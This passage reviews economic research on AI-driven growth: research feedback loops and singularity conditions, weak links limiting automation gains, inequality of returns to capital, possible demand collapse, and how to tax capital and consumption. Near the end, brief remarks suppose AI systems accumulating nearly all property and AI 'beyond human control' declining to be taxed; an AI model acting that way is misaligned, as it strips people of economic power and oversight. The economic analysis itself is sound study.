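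A company could measure σ directly by randomly giving some research teams more staff and others more compute, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment would be expensive. As the cheapest alternative, they suggest surveying managers about how much faster their teams would move with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

### Too many researchers at once

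The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Even if λ is low, enough researchers can make technology improve at any speed.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that it is implausible that adding researchers could speed up progress without limit. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and start again. Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the factory or software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise the limit, but developing those tools also takes research.

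What happens after automation depends on how fast the limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard models are still correct. If it rises more slowly than the number of AI researchers but faster than technology, the explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

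Trammell expects a large, one-time increase in the limit because AI copies can share their work easily. But their similarity is a handicap, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Training can probably make AI teams more varied than they are today.

Some experiments also have steps that must happen in order. A company with more chips can do more training runs at once, but a single run won't finish sooner unless its steps get faster.

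Trammell has no estimate of how fast the limit rises. The usual test is whether software has improved faster than research input has grown. Without that estimate, the test can rule out an explosion but can't establish that one will happen. He proposes giving the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents and recording the group size at which adding agents stops helping.

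### How strong the loop is today

The models so far mostly ask what would happen after AI has taken over a given share of research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether each improvement in today's models already speeds up research enough to sustain itself. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and multiply three quantities:

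(efficiency growth ÷ research growth) × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5

The 6.5 is an estimate of how strongly the index responds to effective compute. It implies that doubling software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. In the baseline calculation, efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the first term is 1. The product then exceeds 1 only if each index point raises research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

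Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate is 9 percent since coding agents appeared, based on what AI engineers report about their own speed-up. A doubling of efficiency therefore makes research about 1.5 times as productive, but it would have to make research twice as productive for AI progress to accelerate by its own power. They conclude that this isn't happening yet, though the feedback loop seems to be getting stronger.

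That conclusion depends on how fast efficiency improves. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of that rate, and each implies a different threshold if research effort still triples every year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 percent would be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, which would raise the thresholds again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's nine authors, writing for METR (2026), describe the calculation as very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

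An acceleration that sustains itself for a while could still run out. If the programs that run a model's calculations on a chip already reach 50 percent of the chip's possible speed, AI can at most double their efficiency. AI may also be much better at improving some parts of its software than others. If two necessary processes each take half of the compute and AI improves only one, total efficiency can at most double.

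AI progress could also accelerate without economic growth accelerating. The loop requires only that AI get better at AI research, where a computer can often check quickly whether a change has worked. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might improve rapidly at this kind of work while improving much more slowly at most other jobs. In the network model, f_S could be near 1 while f_Y stays small.

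### Why the condition gives no dates

The condition for explosive growth depends on shares and exponents but not on speeds, so two economies that both satisfy it can reach the singularity decades apart. If AI does all software research on fixed hardware and software efficiency initially triples every year, the equation dS/dt = S^(2−β), with t in years, gives the following dates.

| β | Years until the equation reaches infinity |
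|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.98 | 46 |
| 1 or more | Never |

All of these values lie within the uncertainty of the estimates for AI software. If software initially grew 20 percent a year instead, every finite date in the table would be about five and a half times as far away. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the software loop has the shortest delays, because it only requires training a new model, and the chip production loop has the longest, because it requires building new factories.

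Toby Ord questions whether to expect a singularity, in which progress reaches infinity at a finite date. Each new system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help build the next, but the equations treat improvement as continuous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) proves that a singularity can't happen if every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time. If each round takes one month and doubles capability, capability rises 4,096-fold in a year but is still finite. If each round multiplies capability by more than the last, growth can be faster than any exponential and still never reach a singularity.

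A singularity requires trips around the feedback loop to get shorter quickly. Ord uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of the computers' speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the singularity comes after four years. Real loops probably can't shrink like that, because building a factory or training a large model takes some minimum time. Ord thinks a more likely path is a period of accelerating growth while AI replaces slow human steps, then steady growth at a much higher rate, and finally a plateau.

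Today's measurements aren't enough to distinguish these paths with confidence. A loop that amplifies itself now may weaken as the easy improvements run out. One that is too weak to amplify itself now may strengthen, and Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening. Ord recommends that AI companies report how long each cycle takes, because that would show how much room there is to shorten it. He adds that AI research could become dangerously fast without an explosion. If AI sped up progress tenfold, companies and governments would have to deal with a decade of change every year.

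## How unautomated tasks limit growth

Faster AI research can speed up the economy, but the tasks that machines can't yet do limit by how much. Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford, estimate how such tasks, which they call weak links, have shaped American growth since 1950 and use the results to simulate the future. The term recalls the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, when rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts how the accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, in which the hardest part to replace limits the whole process.

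### Machines and people since 1950

Jones and Tonetti let machines and people improve at different speeds on every task. Growth in TFP then has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

Baseline growth comes from people getting better at their tasks and from all other gains, such as better product quality. When machines improve faster than people, they add to this growth in proportion to the machines' share of costs, which averaged 35 percent.

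When machines get cheaper gradually, firms automate a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. If both cost $20 for the same work and the machine then improves by 3.6 percent a year relative to the worker, it does the work for about $10 after 20 years. But an AI system that went from being unable to do a job to doing it for a tenth of the wage would save money from the first day.

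It is hard to separate people's improvement at their tasks from the effect of automation. Labor productivity, adjusted for changes in the labor share, rose by 2.3 percent a year. Some of that rise came from automation, because the same workers concentrated on fewer tasks and got more of each done. To calculate how much, Jones and Tonetti assume that firms automate tasks where labor is expensive, meaning that the tasks machines take over in a given year use at least as much labor, on average, as the tasks people keep.

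Moravec's paradox supports this assumption, because work that takes people many hours is often easy for machines. With σ at 0.3 and machines taking over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, the results for private business are

baseline growth ≤ 2.3 − 1.7 / (1 − 0.3) = −0.1 percent a year

machines − people ≥ (1.2 + 0.1) / 0.35 = 3.7 points a year

where 1.2 percent is actual TFP growth. Without rounding, the second result is 3.6. In all the industries studied, machines improved at least 3 points a year faster than people. It may seem strange that people barely improved in 73 years, but official TFP figures already exclude the effect of longer schooling. Jones and Tonetti also ask how much better a college graduate would be today at writing essays or inverting matrices, without a computer, than a graduate in 1950. They think the answer is probably not much.

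### Measuring automation with ChatGPT

No official statistics track the share of tasks done by machines, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each industry, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and estimated how far firms had automated each one in each decade. The industry's figure is the simple average across its tasks. In private business, the estimated share of tasks done by people fell from 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023, or by 1.7 percent a year.

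In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the queries many times, which would show how much the answers vary, but the March version has no error bounds. The published prompt for car manufacturing asks about "the fraction of farms that have automated the task", apparently left over from the agriculture prompt.

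The lists also leave out work that didn't exist in 1950. Jones and Tonetti treat new work as a new way of doing an old task, which keeps the mathematics simple. But if people have moved into new tasks, the share of all tasks done by people fell more slowly than the estimate implies.

### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Jones and Tonetti calculate that private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth if machines had improved at their historical pace but firms had never used them for new tasks after 1950. The machines would have become so good at their existing tasks that those tasks would have cost almost nothing, so further improvement would have done little for the economy. Capital's share of costs would have fallen close to zero instead of rising to 42 percent.

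The calculation assumes that companies would have improved their machines just as fast even with fewer uses for them, which Jones and Tonetti acknowledge is unlikely. It also depends on σ and on ChatGPT's estimates. In the table, the gap is the annual rate at which machines improved minus the rate for people, in percentage points. Automation stops in 1950 for private business and agriculture and in 1987 for the other industries. All figures are lower bounds.

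| | Gap | Gap if automation was half as fast | TFP growth lost, σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 3.6 | 0.1 | 57% | 87% | 134% |
| Agriculture | 3.2 | 0.7 | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| Computers | 9.5 | 2.0 | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Motor vehicles | 5.5 | 1.4 | 48% | 57% | 74% |
| Retail trade | 8.5 | 2.2 | 37% | 50% | 73% |
| Software | 3.8 | −1.0 | 25% | 50% | 95% |

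If ChatGPT overstated the speed of automation by a factor of two, the gap for private business would almost disappear. Machines might still have improved much faster than people, since 0.1 is only a minimum, but the data would no longer show it. The assumption about expensive labor matters just as much, because if newly automated tasks used only half as much labor as the average remaining task, the formula would give the same result as if automation had been half as fast.

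A loss of 134 percent means productivity would have fallen without new automation. With σ at 0.5, baseline growth is at most −0.9 percent a year, so people would have had to get steadily worse at their work, or something else in the economy would have had to deteriorate. A σ of 0.5 is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's estimates, so one of the two is probably too high.

The estimate of how much automation contributed to growth has also changed. In January it was "essentially all" of TFP growth, but Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February seminar, puts it at "around half" of past growth, perhaps by a different definition. It is safer to conclude that automation mattered a great deal than to rely on any particular percentage.

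### Doing some tasks infinitely well

To see how much the remaining tasks hold back output, suppose AI could do some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. Let s be the share of total costs that those tasks account for today. With the production function for tasks introduced earlier, today's output satisfies

1 = s + (1 − s)

where s stands for the tasks that AI will take over and 1 − s for all others. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as the amount of those tasks becomes infinite. This leaves

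(new output / old output)^((σ−1)/σ) = 1 − s

and solving for the gain gives

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti put software at 2 percent of GDP. For cognitive work, they use half of the two-thirds of GDP that goes to labor, so its share of GDP, s, is one-third.

| Gain in output | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited software | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
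| Unlimited cognitive work | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| The same, with displaced workers moving to other work | 48% | 100% | 368% |

The first two rows apply the formula, which assumes "no other changes", a strong assumption for cognitive work because it leaves the displaced workers idle. The last row assumes that they move into the remaining human tasks and do them as well as the people already there, and that the total amount of equipment stays the same. Many office workers would not be good electricians at first, so with σ at 0.3 the gain probably lies between 19 and 48 percent. More investment would raise it further.

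The 2 percent for software is roughly the size of the publishing industry, which includes software companies but leaves out programmers who work for banks or carmakers. Counting them might double the share, but with σ at 0.5 the gain would still be only about 4 percent.

Conversable Economist reports a similar calculation from the published version of Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In that calculation, cognitive work makes up half of all inputs, and replacing all of it raises GDP by 19 percent. That figure fits an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.2, and with σ at 0.3 the gain would be 35 percent.

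The formula already allows for automated tasks becoming a smaller share of costs, so that shift alone doesn't make today's shares misleading. Because of the shift, though, most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. With σ at 0.5, making output unlimited in the first third of the economy raises total output by half, and doing the same in the second third doubles it. When 95 percent of the economy is unlimited, total output is 20 times its original level, and at 99 percent it is 100 times. With σ at 0.3, total output is only 3.6 times its original level at 95 percent and 7.2 times at 99 percent.

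Today's spending shares are a poor guide to the value of things that nobody can buy yet, such as a treatment that would give people several more decades of healthy life. Conversable Economist suggests that such gains in health could matter more to people than AI's effect on growth.

Jobs have weak links too. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that workers' income can rise when machines do part of a job, because the rest of it becomes more valuable. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but their numbers and pay have since risen because they do much more than read scans.

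### Two simulations of the future

In the second half of the paper, Jones and Tonetti model how automation leads to more automation. Better machines raise output, a fixed share of output pays for research, and research improves machines further, which leads firms to automate more tasks. They assume that ideas get harder to find at close to the rate estimated for the whole economy (β = 3), and that people get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, a number they chose "via introspection".

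The model is run under two scenarios for how fast machines improve. One matches the rate in American business since 1950, and the other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they do in the computer industry.

| March 2026 version | History continues | The whole economy is like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
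| Growth per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth per person later | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, if machines end up doing every task |

In the model, long-run growth depends on whether people keep any tasks. If they always keep 3 percent, growth eventually falls to about the rate at which their productivity improves. If machines take over every task, growth explodes. If past trends continue, the two paths look almost the same for 75 years, so growth figures in the coming decades wouldn't show which one the economy was on.

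The faster simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent per person, much faster than the real economy has grown. Its date of 2060 is therefore better understood as about forty years after machines throughout the economy start improving at the computer industry's pace.

In a third version, the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it. What happens then depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ:

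Φ ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / initial growth of total output

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at a constant rate if Φ is below 1. Like the paper, the table assumes that people improve at a rate of 0.5 percent and that growth starts at 3 percent.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half the historical rate) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
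| 1.7% (private business) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| 4% (computers) | 1.83 | 2.07 | 2.83 |

The historical value of Φ is very close to 1, the threshold for explosive growth. The model's value was above 1 in January but 0.95 in March, and 0.95 implies growth of 19 percent a year in the very long run. With σ at 0.3, raising the automation rate from 1.7 to 1.75 percent would bring Φ to 1. ChatGPT can't measure automation that precisely, so we can't tell from the model whether growth would eventually explode. The forecast for the next few decades is more reliable, because the economy changes very slowly when Φ is close to 1.

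Jones's slides from May 2026 show somewhat faster growth than the March results, particularly in the simulation based on computers, which is now called "Moore's Law Everywhere".

| | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| History continues: income in 2060, relative to the old trend | +19% | +13% | +15% |
| Economy like computers: growth in 2040 | not simulated | 9.6% | 13.0% |

*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, a critical blog post by Bayesian Investor from July 2026, reports the same 13 percent but a lower σ of 0.2. The table of Φ shows that a lower σ should slow growth, so Jones and Tonetti must have changed other inputs too.

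### How good is the evidence for σ?

Nobody has directly measured σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, so Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labor. Gechert and colleagues review those studies and find an average elasticity of 0.3, while Young finds 0.4 to 0.5 and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. In the model, σ has to be lower than these estimates because capital replaces labor more easily than one task replaces another. When wages rise, firms can automate more tasks as well as shift spending between tasks.

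This argument supports a σ below 1, perhaps well below, but leaves a wide range of possible values. If the elasticity between capital and labor is 0.3, σ must be below 0.3. If it is 0.7, σ could be 0.5, and unlimited cognitive work would be worth 50 percent of GDP instead of 19 percent before anyone changes jobs.

Computing's falling share of income since 2000 also fits a σ below 1. But spending on AI chips has risen steeply, and all this evidence comes from a time when machines couldn't replace most kinds of worker. With capable AI, companies might work around scarce tasks in ways that nobody has had reason to look for. For example, a builder who can't find electricians might order rooms prewired at a factory.

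### How fast will the remaining tasks disappear?

If 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks are automated each year, automating half of them takes 41 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2 percent, it takes about 16. Both rates come from data that end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have had much effect. The estimate from METR's tests in the previous section is far faster, with AI taking over about 60 percent of the remaining research work every 131 days, but those tests cover a narrow kind of work.

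Jones and Tonetti name some tasks that people will probably do for several more decades, including rewiring a renovated building and calming an elderly patient with dementia at night. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor objects mainly because he expects machines to be better than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs for growth. He expects general-purpose robots as good as a typical human worker around then, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

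He also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labor, which is only partly right. If energy becomes the scarce input, as he expects, a low σ still limits output, but machines can build power plants faster than a population can grow. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks.

History gives some reason to expect slower progress. Jones (2025) notes in *AI and Economic Growth* that electricity and computers took decades to raise output because companies first had to redesign factories and reorganize work. Self-driving cars are a more recent case. They finished a desert race organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005, but twenty years later people still do most of the driving.

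A model of machines that learn from data, in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), also produces a long tail of tasks that are slow to automate. The share of tasks done by humans shrinks more and more slowly, even when machines eventually do everything. If it halved between year 10 and year 20, for example, the next halving might take until year 40. Growth in the model still becomes explosive once capital can accumulate, so a long tail of human tasks doesn't rule it out.

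### What the model leaves out

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the January version as a study of past automation but sees little in it that is specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves every task, whereas real companies would direct research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. The model also can't represent AI that improves AI, because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. Finally, it assumes that AI won't change how productive research is, although AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work.

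All three changes would make growth faster, but it is unclear by how much. Research aimed at bottlenecks helps only if money can solve them, and some tasks may remain unautomated because they are unusually hard. Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a separate input. The existing model can already treat them as machines that suddenly become good at many tasks, but its history of gradual automation doesn't show how large that jump would be.

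He also objects that, in the model, either a person or a machine does each task, and a better machine never makes a person better at it. Many people now use AI as an assistant instead. If AI helps nurses and electricians work faster, productivity on human tasks could grow by much more than 0.5 percent a year, and the weak links would hold the economy back less.

Jones and Tonetti have not published a direct reply. In March they added a simulation based on the computer industry, which addresses part of the criticism by allowing AI to depart from past trends. But the simulation still relies on one industry's history, and computers became cheap without ever being able to do most human work.

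Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward. Faster growth requires machines to take over nearly all the weak links, whereas someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one, for example by using AI to hack the financial system.

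## Models of who receives the gains

Higher output can reach people through rising wages, cheaper goods, larger returns on assets, or transfers. In an economy with an output of 100 and a labor share of 60 percent, workers earn 60. If output doubles while the labor share halves, workers still earn 60, while asset owners' income rises from 40 to 140.

Who gains then depends on who owns the assets. According to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the publicly traded stock that households hold. The next 9 percent own 39 percent, the next 40 percent own 6 percent, and the poorest half own 1 percent. The table splits the example's capital income in these proportions and wages equally. The last column adds a 20 percent tax on capital income, with the revenue shared equally among everyone.

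| Group | Income before | After output doubles | With the tax and transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 50% | 30.4 | 31.4 | 45.1 |
| Next 40% | 26.4 | 32.4 | 41.9 |
| Next 9% | 21.0 | 60.0 | 51.6 |
| Richest 1% | 22.2 | 76.2 | 61.4 |

The poorest half gain 3 percent without the transfer and 48 percent with it. The example overstates the concentration of capital income, because more people own houses than stocks. It also assumes that the tax doesn't reduce output.

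### Can inequality grow without limit?

In the essay, Trammell and his co-author, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argue that under full automation, inequality would keep growing unless governments redistributed wealth. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that fortunes tend to outgrow the rest of the economy because rich people save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. As long as machines need workers, each additional machine earns less and makes workers more valuable, which limits how much inequality grows as wealth accumulates. This limit would disappear once machines could replace workers.

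Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for stocks. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, and Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to benefit much less from automation than companies will.

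Differences in saving would widen the gap further. Suppose two families start with the same wealth and earn 20 percent a year on it. If one reinvests nine-tenths of this income and the other reinvests half, the first will be 33 times as rich after 50 years. Rich families may also earn higher returns, since small savers can't buy shares in most private companies. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in the most recent data.

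None of this implies that most people would be poor. Trammell and Patel say that people may still work after full automation, and that wages may even be very high.

### Replies to Trammell and Patel

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) points out that capital's share of income could rise to 70 or 80 percent and stop there. Unless machines replace people perfectly in every task, the share approaches 100 percent only if capital keeps growing without limit. That requires each additional machine to earn enough to cover its loss of value and give savers the return they want. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent, a dollar of machines has to earn more than 33 cents a year, however many machines there already are. A shortage of land or energy could push the return below that level.

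In Korinek and Suh's simulations, a dollar of machines produces 50 cents a year, which is enough, but they assumed that number. Albrecht may also overstate the effect of obsolescence. A chip that loses value because better ones are on sale can still do the same work, and the next dollar of savings buys more capacity. Unlike physical wear, obsolescence therefore raises the return that owners need without shrinking the useful stock of machines.

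He also objects to Trammell and Patel's proposed remedy, a progressive global tax on capital. If savers insist on earning 5 percent after tax, a 50 percent tax on returns means investments must earn 10 percent before tax. Investors then drop every project that would earn between 5 and 10 percent, so workers have less equipment and their wages fall. An international agreement would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still save less. This argument is strongest during the transition, while wages still depend on equipment. After full automation, the tax's main drawback would be slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept in order to limit inequality.

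In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi replies to Albrecht that transfers can raise workers' consumption even if a tax lowers their wages. He doubts that unequal wealth is a problem in itself when everyone has plenty. If output rose 100-fold, a 1 percent tax shared equally would give each person today's average income. He worries more that wealth can buy political power. He also questions the assumption, made in models of inequality among people, that people would keep their capital. He argues that AI systems would be the best investors and, if the law let them own property, might end up with nearly all of it.

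### Can automation make later generations poorer?

In *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, people may not save enough to build the machines, whereas the models above assume that somebody does. People work when young and live on their savings when old, and savings from wages pay for the economy's physical capital. Some workers write software, and others provide personal services that machines can't.

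When software starts to last longer, programmers earn more at first, because their code keeps its value. Old code then accumulates and competes with new programmers. Programmers' pay falls, many of them move into services, and pay falls there too. Young people save less, so the stock of physical capital shrinks, which lowers wages further.

The economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes a simulation in which the share of code that survives from one period to the next rises from zero to 70 percent. National income rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting point, while capital falls by 65 percent and wages by 25 percent. The simulation assumes a saving rate of 20 percent; if the rate is 85 percent, the same technology leaves everyone permanently better off.

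The result depends on young workers being the only savers. If families plan for all future generations, a shortage of capital raises interest rates, so people save more and the shortage ends. Pension funds or governments could also invest, and they would have time to react because each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years. Benzell and colleagues find that well-designed redistribution can prevent the decline.

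In a related model, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, find that better robots are more likely to harm young workers when saving is low and when buyers readily substitute machine-made goods for human-made ones. In some versions of the model, small improvements in robots do harm, but large ones raise welfare in the long run. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, applies the argument to generative AI. He doubts that new kinds of work will protect wages, because few people can invent new tasks and AI is already better than people at some of this work.

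### Can demand collapse?

Another worry is that nobody would buy what the machines make. In early 2026 a memo by the financial newsletter Citrini unsettled markets by predicting "Ghost GDP", output that enriches the owners of compute but never circulates among consumers. Citadel Securities responded that software jobs were increasing, according to Fortune (2026). Job data from early 2026 are not evidence about an economy in which machines do nearly all the work.

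Imas put the idea into a model in which firms produce only what people want to buy. Some spending, the baseline, doesn't depend on current income. The rest does, so

output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − share of each extra dollar that people spend)

In a numerical example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. With a labor share of 60 percent, people spend 62 cents of each extra dollar overall (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20), and baseline spending of 38 gives an output of 100. AGI reduces the labor share to 5 percent, so people spend only 23.5 cents of each extra dollar. Lower prices raise baseline spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

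The result is very sensitive to how much more people buy when prices fall. The next table uses the same numbers but varies the new baseline.

| Baseline spending after prices fall | Output shrinks if the labor share falls below |
|---|---|
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 80 | No labor share is low enough |

In the example with a baseline of 40, a drop of 3 percentage points in the labor share is enough to shrink the economy. The US labor share has fallen by about 12 points since the early 1950s while output grew several-fold, so people's wants must have grown much more than the example allows. Owners might also find new things to buy, such as treatments that extend life.

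The simple model has no investment, so whatever owners save disappears from the economy. Imas therefore adds investment and calculates that keeping output at 100 would require investing more than 50 percent of it, up from 15 percent. He considers this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable projects. If there aren't, and interest rates can't fall far enough, output drops to about 37. But in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, households invest 56 percent of output because machines that can replace workers are so profitable. A collapse therefore requires those machines to be unprofitable, perhaps because too few people can afford what they make.

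A collapse in demand would require machines to take over almost all work, owners to want little more than they have, and governments to do nothing. Imas finds each condition conceivable but doubts that all three would hold at once. He expects weak demand to slow growth rather than reverse it. In *Robots Are Us*, by contrast, people become poorer because those who receive the gains save too little, not because they spend too little.

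Individual companies might still automate too much. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a sector in which each layoff reduces spending on every firm's products. Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI can do the same work for $30. Suppose also that workers spend half their pay in the sector, and that new jobs or benefits replace 30 percent of lost pay. Each layoff then saves the firm $70 and costs the sector $35 in sales. If the sector has ten equal firms, the firm that lays off the worker loses only $3.50 of those sales.

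Each additional task costs more to integrate with AI, so firms automate until integrating one more would cost $66.50. If they decided together, they would stop at $35 and automate about half as much. A tax of $31.50 per automated task would remove the difference. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that basic income and a tax on capital income would not, because neither changes what a firm gains from automating one more task.

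The basic model keeps each firm's output constant, so lost demand lowers prices instead of production. It measures the damage by adding up profits and wages, which leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices. It therefore shows that firms can hurt one another by automating, but not that society as a whole loses.

### Differences between countries

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. They had many workers with little equipment, so importing machines and know-how raised output quickly. Trammell and Patel argue that this catch-up growth would slow or stop under full automation, because having more workers would no longer make a country a better place to put machines. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital its people owned at the start.

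A country can host many machines and still receive little of the income. American companies are building data centers in the Gulf states because of the oil there. Their output counts toward local GDP, but the profits go to the owners abroad. In the earlier estimate, a chip-hour cost its owner $1.88, of which 14 cents was electricity. A country that supplied only the power would receive about 7 percent of that cost, plus any taxes it collected.

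Income from natural resources won't make up the difference for most countries. It is about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own a large share of the resources in developing countries, including about half of those in South Africa. Energy exporters would do better if energy became the main bottleneck.

Countries that sell labor are more exposed. Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from call centers, and AI lowers the price of a call by 80 percent. If its workers match the new price, the country earns $2 billion for the same work and its foreign customers save $8 billion. People in the country could also use cheap AI, which might help most where doctors and teachers are scarce. But the country would still need exports or foreign assets to pay for imported chips and services. Free downloadable models would reduce what the country pays AI companies, but not what it pays for computing.

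Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, calls the global distribution of income the most severe part of the distribution problem. Governments mostly tax and support their own residents, so a country can't easily tax the profits of AI companies based elsewhere. It can tax AI services sold to its residents, but those residents might bear most of the tax.

Competition for capital also makes taxing it harder. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor then puts all new money in the other. If capital earns 5 percent a year, Trammell and Patel estimate that the investor will have twice as much of it there as in the country that raised its tax after about a decade. With returns of 100 percent, this takes less than a year. The country that attracts the most capital could also outgrow the others so quickly that they could no longer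 put pressure on it.

### Taxes on consumption, capital and compute

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, recommend different taxes for two stages. In the first, machines replace most labor but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Wage taxes then raise little revenue, and Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing consumption. A 25 percent tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on both wages and existing wealth, so it also reaches owners who don't work. If the government returns the money as equal payments, the tax and payments together are progressive.

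A tax on capital income penalizes saving, and the penalty grows the longer people save. If an investment earns 10 percent a year, a 50 percent tax on that income leaves the saver with 37 percent less after ten years than they would have without the tax, and 75 percent less after thirty. A constant consumption tax doesn't penalize saving, because the rate is the same whenever people spend.

People can also evade consumption taxes or avoid them by producing things at home, and an unexpected increase hits retirees who have already paid tax on their savings. A flat consumption tax also lets wealth concentrate among those who save the most. Trammell and Patel therefore prefer a progressive tax on capital if the aim is to spread power as well as consumption. They think a tax on large inheritances would do less to discourage saving than other capital taxes, because about half of what people leave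 behind is money they had meant to spend before they died.

Some capital income is easier to tax without doing harm. Korinek and Lockwood separate the normal return, which investors need before they will invest, from *rents*, which are any earnings beyond that. An AI company with a monopoly might earn large rents, which a government could tax heavily without discouraging investment. However, it is hard to tell rents from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded. Land and other natural resources also earn rents, but a tax on those rents can't raise more than their share of income.

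In the second stage, AI systems own much of the capital and use it for purposes other than human consumption. The government then has to tax the capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because taking too much now leaves less to grow for later. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. If people care more about having steady consumption over time, the tax rate rises to 11 percent in one example.

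Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why AI systems beyond human control would let people tax them. If people remain in control, he thinks taxing capital is less radical than it sounds. Most countries already tax capital, and doing so can help citizens see the economic system as legitimate, which may be worth some lost investment.

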